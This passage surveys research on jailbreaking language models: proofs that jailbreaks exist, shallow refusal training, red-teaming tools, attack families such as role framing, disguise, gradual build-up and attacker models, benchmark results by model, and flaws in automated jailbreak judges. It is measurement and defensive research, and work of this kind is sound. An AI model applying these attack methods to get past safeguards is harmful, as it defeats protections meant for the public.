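An outside classifier is trained only to classify text, so an attacker can't exploit training to be helpful, as they can with the model. Mismatched generalisation still applies, because the classifier also learned from examples and may miss a request or answer unlike any of them. The risk is greater if the classifier is much less capable than the model and can't decode disguised text that the model understands. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

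### Whether every model can be jailbroken

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) give a proof that treats a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Training may make the bad source very unlikely, but if its share remains above zero and its text can be distinguished from the good source's, some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour. A longer prompt can do so more reliably.

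The reasoning follows the ordinary rules for updating probabilities. Suppose that the bad source starts with a probability of one in a million, and that each sentence of a prompt is twice as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one. Each sentence then doubles the odds of the bad source. After 20 sentences the odds have grown about a million times, so the two sources are about equally likely. After 30 sentences the bad source has a probability of about 99.9%, and a model that continues the text in the most plausible way will behave badly.

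The length of the prompt needed depends on how quickly the evidence builds up. If each sentence raised the odds by only 1%, reaching even odds would take about 1,400 sentences, and the prompt might be too long for the model to accept. The proof shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not that an attacker could find it in a reasonable time. It also assumes that the model keeps behaving like a fixed mixture, whereas developers can train a model to refuse when it sees a long run of suspicious text.

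Language models commonly give every possible text some probability, however small, so training seldom removes a behaviour completely. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes the same observation about false statements and points out that it is more useful to ask how large the probability is. A probability of one in a trillion matters little for accidental errors, but it can matter more for jailbreaks because an attacker can choose a prompt that makes the rare behaviour common.

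The theorem is about the text a model produces and doesn't directly cover a system in which another program, such as a classifier, can block the answer. With a perfect classifier, the probability of a harmful answer reaching the user would be zero, and the proof would not apply. Real classifiers miss some harmful answers, so a small probability remains. But the attacker needs a prompt that both makes the model give a harmful answer and gets past the classifier, and Wolf and colleagues don't show that one exists. The operator can also close an account after repeated attempts.

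Chen and colleagues give a different argument that jailbreaks are inevitable, taken from earlier work. Its premises are that no training set covers every fact, a model can't retrieve every fact reliably, natural language leaves a user's intent ambiguous, and no fact-checking step can catch every mistake. Most of these premises are about factual errors, and a model doesn't need complete knowledge to decline a request for ransomware. Only the ambiguity of intent bears directly on refusals, since a defender and an attacker may ask the same question. Even that doesn't make jailbreaks inevitable for every system, because a model that refused everything would be safe from them, though it would be as useless as a model that avoids errors by always saying "I don't know".

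### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their base models assigned to successive tokens of an answer to a harmful request. The probabilities differed most in the first few tokens. Safety training had mostly taught the models to begin with a refusal, and once an answer had begun in some other way, they continued it much as the base models would.

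Conversely, when Qi and colleagues started a base model's answer with the opening words of a refusal, the model usually went on to refuse, although it had no safety training. This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives, because the language-modeling objective favors a plausible continuation of whichever answer has begun. An attack therefore only has to change how the answer starts.

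Qi and colleagues worked with small open models, mainly from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, so the result may not apply to the leading companies' current models. They also found a partial remedy, which was to train a model on examples in which an answer starts harmful and then turns into a refusal. This made the model more resistant to several attacks. The weakness therefore seems to come from a common training method, which developers can change, and the finding doesn't imply a general limit on what training can do. An outside classifier that reads the whole answer doesn't depend on how the answer begins.

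### A proposed common cause

In *LLM Lies*, Yao and colleagues (2023) drew an early connection between jailbreaks and factual errors. The paper's subtitle describes hallucinations as "features as adversarial examples". An adversarial example is an input altered to cause a particular mistake. They searched automatically for changes to a prompt that would make a model state a chosen falsehood, and found that even meaningless strings could work. Attackers can use similar searches to find jailbreaks, so the same kind of tool can cause both faults. This doesn't show that the errors a model makes in ordinary use have the same cause as jailbreaks.

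Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*, go further and try to prove a shared mechanism. They write down a loss function for each fault, which is a formula that gives a lower number the closer a model comes to some goal. For a jailbreak, the goal is a harmful answer y* that the attacker has chosen:

jailbreak loss = −log p(y* | input)

The loss reaches zero if the model is certain to give that answer. The hallucination loss uses attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much weight to give each part of its input as it writes. If A(i,t) is the attention that output token i gives to a chosen input position t, then:

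hallucination loss = Σᵢ [ −log A(i,t) + λ Σ_{j≠t} log A(i,j) ]

The first part rewards attention to the chosen position, and the second penalizes attention to every other position j. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the second part counts.

Jin and colleagues' first proposition is that the hallucination and jailbreak losses approach the same value as the model concentrates on its targets and λ goes to zero. Their second is that when λ is large, the main part of the hallucination gradient lines up with the jailbreak gradient. A gradient measures how a loss changes when each part of the input changes slightly. They infer that changes that affect one fault will probably affect the other.

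### Problems with the proof

The hallucination loss measures whether attention goes to a position that the experimenters chose, without reference to truth, and a model can attend strongly to the right or wrong part of its input. Jin and colleagues argue that hallucinations occur when attention goes to irrelevant material, which is plausible for some errors. But this theory doesn't explain the errors of Kalai and colleagues' model with no information about a birthday, because that model would have nothing relevant to attend to.

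The two propositions also require incompatible values of λ. For any fixed λ above zero, the hallucination loss falls without limit as attention to the other positions vanishes, because the logarithm of a number approaching zero goes to minus infinity, while the jailbreak loss can't fall below zero. The first proposition therefore requires λ to shrink quickly to zero, but the second requires λ to be much greater than one.

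Even with λ at zero, the jailbreak and hallucination losses need not be equal. Suppose a model has 32,000 tokens to choose from, the target token's raw score is 10, and every other token scores 0. The standard formula for turning scores into probabilities then gives a jailbreak loss of about 0.9 for the target token, while full attention to the chosen position makes the hallucination loss zero. Jin and colleagues' argument that the losses are equal is partly circular, because they set the difference between the losses to zero and solve for the conditions that would make this true.

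Even if the first proposition held, it would be unsurprising for both losses to fall as the model concentrates on a target, because both are designed to reward that concentration. A loss that rewarded the model for reciting a recipe would fall in the same way. The second proposition has a similar weakness. The component that the two gradients share describes how attention responds to changes in the input, so the gradient of any loss that depends on the same attention step could contain it.

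### The experiments on two models

Jin and colleagues tested their propositions on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two open models that accept images as well as text. They took 50 commonsense questions from Yao and colleagues, switched off the image input and used an automated search to reduce each loss. The two losses fell together on both models, and their gradients were very similar. On MiniGPT-4, the cosine similarity between the gradients (1 means the same direction) was 0.934 when λ was 0.1 and 0.968 when λ was 100. The rank correlation between the gradients rose from 0.958 to 0.977 on MiniGPT-4 and from 0.934 to 0.966 on LLaVA-1.5.

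Jin and colleagues do not report the gradient similarity for an unrelated goal, such as the recipe, for comparison. If that were also above 0.9, the high similarity would reflect the models' structure rather than anything specific to hallucinations or jailbreaks. The similarity was also already high when λ was 0.1, although the second proposition explains it only for large values of λ.

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Jin and colleagues tested four methods on both problems. Two of the methods, OPERA and VCD, were designed to reduce hallucinations, and the other two, Goal Prioritization and AdaShield-Static, were designed to resist jailbreaks. The tests used two sets of 500 questions for hallucinations, HallusionBench and AutoHallusion, and two attacks for jailbreaks, FigStep and MML, which convey prohibited requests partly through images. Higher numbers are better in the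 first four rows of the table, and lower numbers are better in the last four.

| Test | Model | No method | OPERA | VCD | Goal Prioritization | AdaShield-Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench, correct | LLaVA-1.5 | 19.6% | 42.8% | 35.6% | 32.4% | 30.2% |
| AutoHallusion, correct | LLaVA-1.5 | 15.4% | 40.0% | 32.4% | 28.6% | 26.8% |
| HallusionBench, correct | MiniGPT-4 | 15.2% | 41.2% | 33.2% | 30.4% | 28.6% |
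| AutoHallusion, correct | MiniGPT-4 | 12.8% | 37.8% | 36.4% | 27.6% | 25.8% |
| FigStep, attack success | LLaVA-1.5 | 82.2% | 34.8% | 30.6% | 36.4% | 27.8% |
| MML, attack success | LLaVA-1.5 | 86.4% | 40.4% | 37.6% | 43.0% | 37.2% |
| FigStep, attack success | MiniGPT-4 | 74.8% | 27.4% | 25.2% | 28.6% | 23.6% |
| MML, attack success | MiniGPT-4 | 85.4% | 45.0% | 41.8% | 48.4% | 31.6% |

Every method helped on every test. The hallucination methods even beat Goal Prioritization against both attacks on both models, although AdaShield-Static did best each time. This pattern is the best reason to take the idea of a connection seriously.

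But the pattern has simpler explanations than a shared mechanism. Both jailbreak defences add instructions to the prompt. AdaShield-Static tells the model to examine the image carefully, and Goal Prioritization has it write down its thoughts before answering. Either instruction could make a model more accurate about pictures even without a shared mechanism. A neutral instruction of similar length would have been a useful control. Conversely, OPERA and VCD change how the model picks its words, which may disrupt an attack that depends on the model reading an image in a particular way. Jin and colleagues don't report how often the methods made the models refuse harmless requests, so some of the drop in attack success could come from models becoming less willing to answer.

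Both models are also small, with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and date from 2023. They start with poor scores on both problems, so almost any intervention has plenty of room to improve them. The results may not carry over to current models, which read images far better and have had much more refusal training.

A later paper, *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025), reports the opposite effect, finding that making models more truthful often weakened their refusals. It attributes this to components that carry information about both hallucination and refusal, so that adjusting one disturbs the other. This supports the idea that the two faults overlap in the model, but it contradicts the hope that a remedy for one will generally help with the other. Separating the features linked to refusal from those linked to hallucination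 reduced the side effect, which suggests that the overlap is only partial.

Reducing a model's factual errors may make it more or less likely to comply with harmful requests, depending on the method. Teaching a model to abstain when unsure makes it decline more often, and it could plausibly decline more harmful requests as well. A method that makes a model more likely to state what it learned in training could also make it more likely to state what its developer wants it to withhold.

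## Experiments with jailbreaking tools

Theory suggests that jailbreaks exist for most models, but it doesn't show how hard they are to find. Researchers measure this difficulty with jailbreaking tools, which can make thousands of attempts in the time a person needs for a few. Recent tests found large differences between companies' models. In July 2026, one collection of fairly simple attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two leading models and none for two others.

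### The parts of a tool

A jailbreaking tool starts with a source of prohibited requests, usually a fixed list so that testers can compare results. A generator turns each request into one or more attempts, for example by rewording it or adding text around it. The tool sends each attempt to the target model and passes the answer to a judge for scoring. The judge may be as basic as a search for refusal phrases. The simplest tools then report the scores. In others, the generator uses the judge's score, and often the target's answer, to write the next attempt.

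Without a loop, testers can prepare all the attempts in advance and send the same ones to every model. These fixed attacks require few resources and make models easy to compare. Adaptive attacks, which use the loop, require more resources because each target needs a new search, but they can find weaknesses that a prepared list would miss. They also depend more heavily on the judge, because its mistakes will misdirect the search as well as distort the final score.

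Two well-known open-source tools are garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, and PyRIT, from Microsoft. Garak comes with many ready-made tests, called probes, and with detectors that check the answers. Some probes test for jailbreaks and prompt injection, and others check whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist. After a run, garak logs the prompts and answers and reports the share of answers that passed each test. An answer passes if the detector finds nothing wrong with it, though the detector can miss problems. If the detector flags 12 of 200 answers to a jailbreak probe, the pass rate is 94% and the attack success rate is 6%.

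PyRIT provides components that the tester assembles into a test. The tester chooses the requests, the ways of altering them, the target and the judge, and can have a second model hold a conversation with the target. PyRIT stores the conversations and their scores, which the tester can use to calculate success rates.

Testing a finished product takes more work than testing a bare model. In *LLMHaxor Update*, Walton (2026), a security consultant who has written a small tool of his own, describes the practical problems. Testers used to have to write code to connect PyRIT to a client's application. Tools such as garak now make this easier, but testers still have to keep the session logged in and format messages correctly. Walton warns that otherwise the test may not reach the layer they meant to examine. If the login has expired, for example, they could mistakenly conclude that the model resists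 every attack.

### Kinds of attack

Jailbreaks fall into a few families according to the weakness they exploit:

- Role and framing attacks put a request in a setting that seems to make it acceptable, such as a story or a professional task. They exploit what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives.
- Disguise hides the subject of a request, for example in a code or a rare language. It exploits mismatched generalisation, since refusal training covers mostly plain requests.
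- Gradual build-up spreads a request over a conversation, so that no single message looks very harmful and each answer makes the next step seem normal.
- Automated search changes an attempt piece by piece and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to complying. Some methods need access to the model's internal calculations, while others need only its answers.
- A second model can act as the attacker, reading the target's refusals and writing new attempts in ordinary language.

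Attackers often combine these techniques, which makes it hard to tell what range of attacks a test covers. To address this, the industry consortium MLCommons published a classification in February 2026 as version 0.7 of its jailbreak benchmark. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal et al., 2026) sorts attacks by how they work rather than by the harm they lead to, and assigns each prompt to exactly one of 17 mechanisms. Testers can then state which mechanisms a benchmark includes. The classification covers only attacks that fit in a single message, so it excludes those that build up gradually over several messages.

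### From HarmBench to the MLCommons benchmark

Early jailbreak studies were hard to compare because researchers calculated costs and success rates in incompatible ways. Many also kept their prompts or code private, so others could not repeat the work. The 2024 benchmark *JailbreakBench* responded to these problems with a fixed set of requests, a shared judge and an open collection of jailbreaks. *HarmBench*, from the same year, gave researchers a common way to compare automated attacks and used specially trained classifiers as judges.

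Publishing everything made the results easier to check, but it also weakened the benchmarks over time. Maple and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model on public prompts, or tune it against a public judge, and raise its score without making it more robust. MLCommons therefore keeps its attacks secret and lets approved reviewers examine them, so outsiders have to take more on trust.

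MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the first version, compared each system's safety grade for plain requests with its grade under jailbreaks. Of the 39 systems, 35 received a lower grade under jailbreaks, and six of those fell by two grades. The results didn't name the systems. Version 0.7 contained no model results because MLCommons wanted to settle the classification before testing more models.

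Version 1.0, from October 2026, names the models it tests. It uses 264 requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, each sent both plainly and in altered form. Maple and colleagues call the resulting fall in the rate of safe answers the "resilience gap". They tested eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and reported results for 11 attacks. Role-play, stock templates and structured formats wrapped around the request succeeded most often. Unsafe answers increased most for requests about violent crime and weapons of mass destruction.

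The gap averaged 7.57 percentage points but varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which had up to 31 billion parameters. If the overall average gives all eight models equal weight, the gap for the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than in response to plain requests.

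A negative gap might mean that a model is robust, but the model could also have failed to interpret the altered request, or refused it because its style matched a known jailbreak, regardless of content. A model that refuses based on style might also refuse a harmless question in the same style, and might still comply with a harmful request in a new style. The judge may also have made mistakes.

The large gap for smaller models needs some caution too. Maple and colleagues tuned the attacks to work well on three development models, then discovered that one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, was among the three smaller models in the test. They had also used Qwen2.5-7B to write the prompts for one attack, so its gap may be too large.

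They also could not reproduce some of the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks. Differing definitions of success explain part of this, but the original papers also often tested older and weaker models, and an attack tuned to one model may work poorly on another. A high success rate in a paper from 2023 is therefore weak evidence about a current model. The MLCommons results are also weak evidence about commercial chatbots, because the benchmark left out closed models, and companies often add further safeguards to these.

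### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, tested four closed models through the same interfaces that paying developers use, so its attacks also had to get past any safeguards outside the models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. An attacker can combine them in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced tester put together.

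There were 72 requests in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Sending all 360 requests with all 1,500 combinations to four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so Timm and colleagues tested in stages.

Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it for any area where it worked on fewer than half. With only eight requests, a weak combination could pass by luck. One that works 20% of the time would pass about 6% of the time, so if all 1,500 were that weak, about 84 would still pass in each area. They therefore tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, and tested those that worked on at least half of these on the full set of 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least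 one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000, if one exists |

An attacker choosing at random would need to try about 16 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's choices were universal far more often, 77% of the time for Grok and 46% for Gemini. The expert's choices mostly succeeded in the same areas as the random ones, so the expert's knowledge seems to have saved effort rather than uncovered new weaknesses.

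The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's summary for general readers, warns that they are not market prices. When Timm and colleagues estimated the cost in other ways, the amounts changed but the ranking of the models did not, so the ranking is more reliable than any single figure. The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, since the automated judge missed about 24% of the successes in a human-labelled sample.

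A newer version of a model is not always harder to jailbreak. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, and none of these worked on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Finding no jailbreak doesn't mean that a model is safe. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all about 5% of the time. With more than 100 million possible combinations, 0.3% would be more than 300,000 jailbreaks. FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, although Timm and colleagues say these can be especially effective against the most robust models. The test's limits soon became clear with GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July, and by August 3, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that researchers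 had found a universal jailbreak that made it help with cyberattacks.

### The time an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Unlike FAR.AI's tool, the specialists can invent a new attack if the known ones fail. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

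The Institute compares how long it took to jailbreak two systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one system. The other required a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

This comparison shows that safeguards can make an attack take much more effort, but it covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't show that the whole industry improved at that rate. The Institute found that jailbreaks for other subjects were often much easier to find, and that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available attacks. Open-weight models were especially hard to protect, because anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch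 off any safeguards outside the model.

More capable models were not reliably more robust. Using data from a public attack competition, the Institute found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributes robustness mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences. That fits FAR.AI's results, in which the cost of an attack varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models released within months of each other.

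Expert time and dollar cost do not measure real harm. The Institute cautions that a model's compliance does not show whether its information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. An attacker may also need materials, skill and a way to avoid being caught. These tests can show that a weakness exists and how much expert time or money it takes to find compared with weaknesses in other models, which helps a developer decide where to spend money on defences.

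### Models as automated attackers

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested how well a model can do the expert's job. He used HackAgent, a tool developed by the security laboratory of his employer, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Open-weight models with their refusals removed attacked three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1. The test used 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from fraud to child safety. He counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer as harmful.

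He compared four types of attack. In a tree search, the attacker model writes several attempts and develops the most promising ones based on the target's responses. In iterative refinement, it keeps rewriting an attempt in response to refusals. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once to make it more convincing and gets no feedback. The fourth type, fixed disguises and templates, uses no attacker model. The table gives the attack success rates, counting a whole search as one attempt.

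| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises and templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Franco completed only part of the refinement tests, so their figures are less comparable than the others. Even so, refinement was clearly more effective than fixed attacks. Well-known disguises almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, while an attacker model that could read the target's answers succeeded on several percent of requests without human help.

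Franco's tree search got harmful answers to 11.4% of the cybersecurity requests it put to Opus 4.8, while Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in the same model. These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. FAR.AI looked for one technique that works on at least three quarters of a set of requests, whereas Franco's tool wrote new prompts for every request and needed only one prompt per request to work.

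The success rate also varies by subject. Tree search succeeded on 0.6% of cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 but on 10.2% of those about child safety, a subject FAR.AI did not test. This agrees with the UK Institute's finding that companies defend some subjects much better than others.

Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 overall, mainly because the success rate of persuasion attacks rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. Part of that rise may come from the newer attacker model that Franco used against Fable 5.1. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of all the attacks by similar amounts. That isn't certain, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a tree search can make up for weak writing by trying again. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done so. He considers the direction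 of the change more reliable than its size.

Fable 5 did better partly because it answered less often. Across the tree search and persuasion tests, it returned text in only 56% of attempts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 91% for Opus 4.8. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that tree search breaks the two models about equally easily once they reply. Persuasion still succeeded more often against Opus 4.8 (3.1% of answered attempts) than against Fable 5 (0.7%). But these percentages are not directly comparable, because each model answered a different set of prompts. The rates in the table are the better measure of protection, since an attacker also gets nothing from a blocked request. The experiment did not measure how often the models also block harmless requests, which determines how much the blocking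 affects ordinary users.

### Success over repeated tries

An attack that seldom works can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it. Suppose that each try has a 2% chance of success and that the tries are independent. The chance that 50 tries all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. An attacker needs only 35 tries for a roughly even chance of at least one success.

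A success rate means little unless the tester states how many times each request was tried. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists mixing single-try and many-try attacks as a common fault in safety testing. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, argues that HarmBench and MLCommons' AILuminate understate the risk from repeated attempts because they test single exchanges.

But the 64% figure can be badly wrong if the tries are not independent. An average of 2% might mean that 10% of requests have a 20% chance of working on each try, while the other 90% have no chance. After 50 tries, nearly all of the vulnerable requests would have worked and none of the others, for a total of about 10% rather than 64%. In the extreme case, the software always picks the most likely token, so repeating a prompt doesn't help because it normally produces the same answer.

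The tries may also not be independent because of what the attacker and the operator do. An adaptive attacker learns from each refusal, so later tries may have a better chance than the first. The operator may notice a run of suspicious requests and close the account before the fiftieth try.

Franco's tree searches suggest that requests do differ in difficulty. Each search had up to three steps, and for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, just over half of the successes came at the first step and few came at the third. If every step had the same small chance of success, only about a third would have come at the first. The difference fits a pattern in which easy requests succeed early and harder ones remain. This evidence is indirect because the steps of a search are not identical tries, but it suggests that extrapolating from a single-try success rate would overstate the success rate over many tries.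 To measure the success rate over 50 tries, a tester should try each request 50 times and count how many requests succeed at least once.

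## Checks on whether jailbroken answers are correct

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusal and still produce a false answer. Suppose a tester uses a jailbreak to send a model 100 prohibited requests. The model answers 80 of them, 50 of the answers address the request, and 20 are correct. The attack success rate is 80%, 50% or 20%, depending on whether success means any answer, a relevant answer or a correct one. A second model that answers 60 requests, 30 of them correctly, looks safer than the first if any answer counts as a success, but more dangerous if only correct answers count.

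Published results contain similar reversals. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack whose success rate, as scored by a keyword rule, was 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the answers instead, the rates were 64% and 36%, so which model appeared weaker depended on the scoring method.

### How judges work and go wrong

The simplest judge, a keyword rule, counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, even gibberish. The rule can also miss real successes, perhaps because a model may apologise or add a warning before complying. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a persuasion attack that had a 0% success rate on every model under a keyword rule, while a stricter judge measured rates of up to 43%.

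A trained classifier, a model that has learned from answers labelled harmful or harmless, takes little compute to run. But Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, warn that classifiers perform poorly on content unlike their training examples and can't assess specific technical claims. A general-purpose model can also judge answers using a rubric, a written set of scoring questions. It handles more subjects than a classifier, but it may refuse to assess dangerous material and can only catch errors on subjects covered in its training.

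Human experts can judge correctness best, but they are slow and expensive, so testers often hire non-expert labellers. These labellers can tell whether a model complied, but usually not whether a chemical procedure would work.

### StrongREJECT

A 2023 paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time, and it included the opening of what looked like bomb-making instructions. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried the same attack and read the full answers, which were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

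They assembled 313 prohibited requests that leading models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. Their judge model decides whether an answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5)/2, or 0.625. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with the lowest rating for both.

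Five hired labellers then rated 1,361 answers from 17 jailbreaks and four models. One of the models, Dolphin, had been retrained to remove its refusals. The table compares several judges with the labellers. A positive average error means the judge overrated the answers. The last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks used on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the labellers' ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

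| Judge | Average error (scale of 0 to 1) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.208 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |

The keyword rule overrated answers by almost half the scale and tended to rank less effective jailbreaks above more effective ones. The HarmBench classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric did far better, though easy cases improved both results. The rubric's typical absolute error was 0.077 over all answers but 0.196 over those that the labellers found at least partly harmful.

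Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks also make models less capable. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model that answers prohibited requests even without one, so any change in score had to come from the quality of its answers. They also applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. But an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have got nearly perfect scores from all three ordinary models tested.

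The StrongREJECT rubric still doesn't ask whether an answer is true. A specific, convincing and false answer can get full marks.

### BabyBLUE

Mei and colleagues tried to check correctness directly. Their benchmark, BabyBLUE, first uses the HarmBench classifier and a model without refusal training to discard answers that don't comply. Later checks, which depend on the request, test whether the text is coherent and uses the details supplied, run any code in an isolated environment, and compare technical claims with reference answers from experts. Mei and colleagues call all the failures "hallucinations", including answers that are only off topic.

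They ran 16 attack methods on 28 models, and success rates generally fell under the stricter judge. They also wrote or revised 100 requests whose answers were easier to check for correctness. For one attack on the open model Vicuna-7B, the keyword rule reported 77% success on these requests, the HarmBench classifier 58% and BabyBLUE 27%. For a tree-search attack on Llama 2 7B, the three figures were 31%, 9% and zero.

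Experts then reviewed 200 answers and found 90 of them genuinely harmful:

| Judge | Harmful answers accepted (of 90) | Other answers accepted (of 110) | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 40 | 55 | 95 |
| HarmBench classifier | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| BabyBLUE | 68 | 11 | 79 |

The keyword rule accepted 95 answers, the closest total to the true figure of 90, but most of those 95 should have been rejected. The total was close only because the rule also rejected a similar number of answers it should have accepted. A plausible overall success rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge works.

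BabyBLUE wrongly accepted far fewer answers, though it missed 22 harmful ones. The comparison favours it somewhat, because half of the 200 answers came from its own set of requests. When BabyBLUE has no reference answer, it relies on what the judge model learned in training.

### Later tests of the judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,642 human labels. The labeled answers came from four open models under five kinds of attack, and a StrongREJECT classifier had already marked all of them as harmful. People agreed with the classifier in only 1,437 cases, about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts are clear.) Four other judges rated a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, and on average they did little better than chance.

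These judges may still be useful in ordinary testing, because the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge can recognise and so consisted largely of hard cases. But automated attacks tend to find such cases. One attack in the audit makes up to 10,000 slightly different attempts at a request. If a judge wrongly accepts one refusal in 1,000, that many attempts will produce about ten false successes, and most studies count a request as broken after only one success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for the judge's errors.

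Using several judges doesn't reliably solve the problem, since the judges in the audit were sometimes unanimously wrong. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two newer judges disagreed with each other, giving success rates that differed by about 30% for the same two models. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) is more reassuring. It found judges robust on two safety benchmarks that mostly need yes-or-no verdicts, but fragile on one that uses a scale from 1 to 6. It did not restrict its tests to answers that had already misled another judge, which may explain much of the difference.

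The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether a model complied, not whether its answer was accurate. Malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful, so probably fewer than 22% of answers were both harmful and correct.

Agreement with human labels is also an incomplete test of a judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six judging methods on the same underlying model and found that StrongREJECT and JADES, which splits a request into smaller criteria, agreed best with human labels. But *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 154 answers that models had written to look harmful while containing deliberate errors, and StrongREJECT accepted 95.5% of them and JADES 79.2%. A model asked for a simple verdict accepted 57.8%, and still accepted 57.1% when it could search the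 web.

Wu and colleagues propose a judge called SEAV, which splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources and then checks the order of the steps. It accepted 42.2% of the deliberately false answers, which was the lowest share but still high. Wu and colleagues did not confirm that every answer was wrong, so some of these acceptances may have been right. On three of four public benchmarks, SEAV rejected 22.1% to 51.0% of the sampled answers that had previously counted as successes.

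The order of steps matters because most multi-step answers in these benchmarks respond to requests for a procedure. When Wu and colleagues rearranged everyday instructions so that they no longer worked, StrongREJECT changed its verdict in 1.5% of cases and SEAV in 61%. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes another approach, giving the judge a reference answer for comparison, but someone then has to produce a reliable reference for each dangerous request.

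### Questions with known answers

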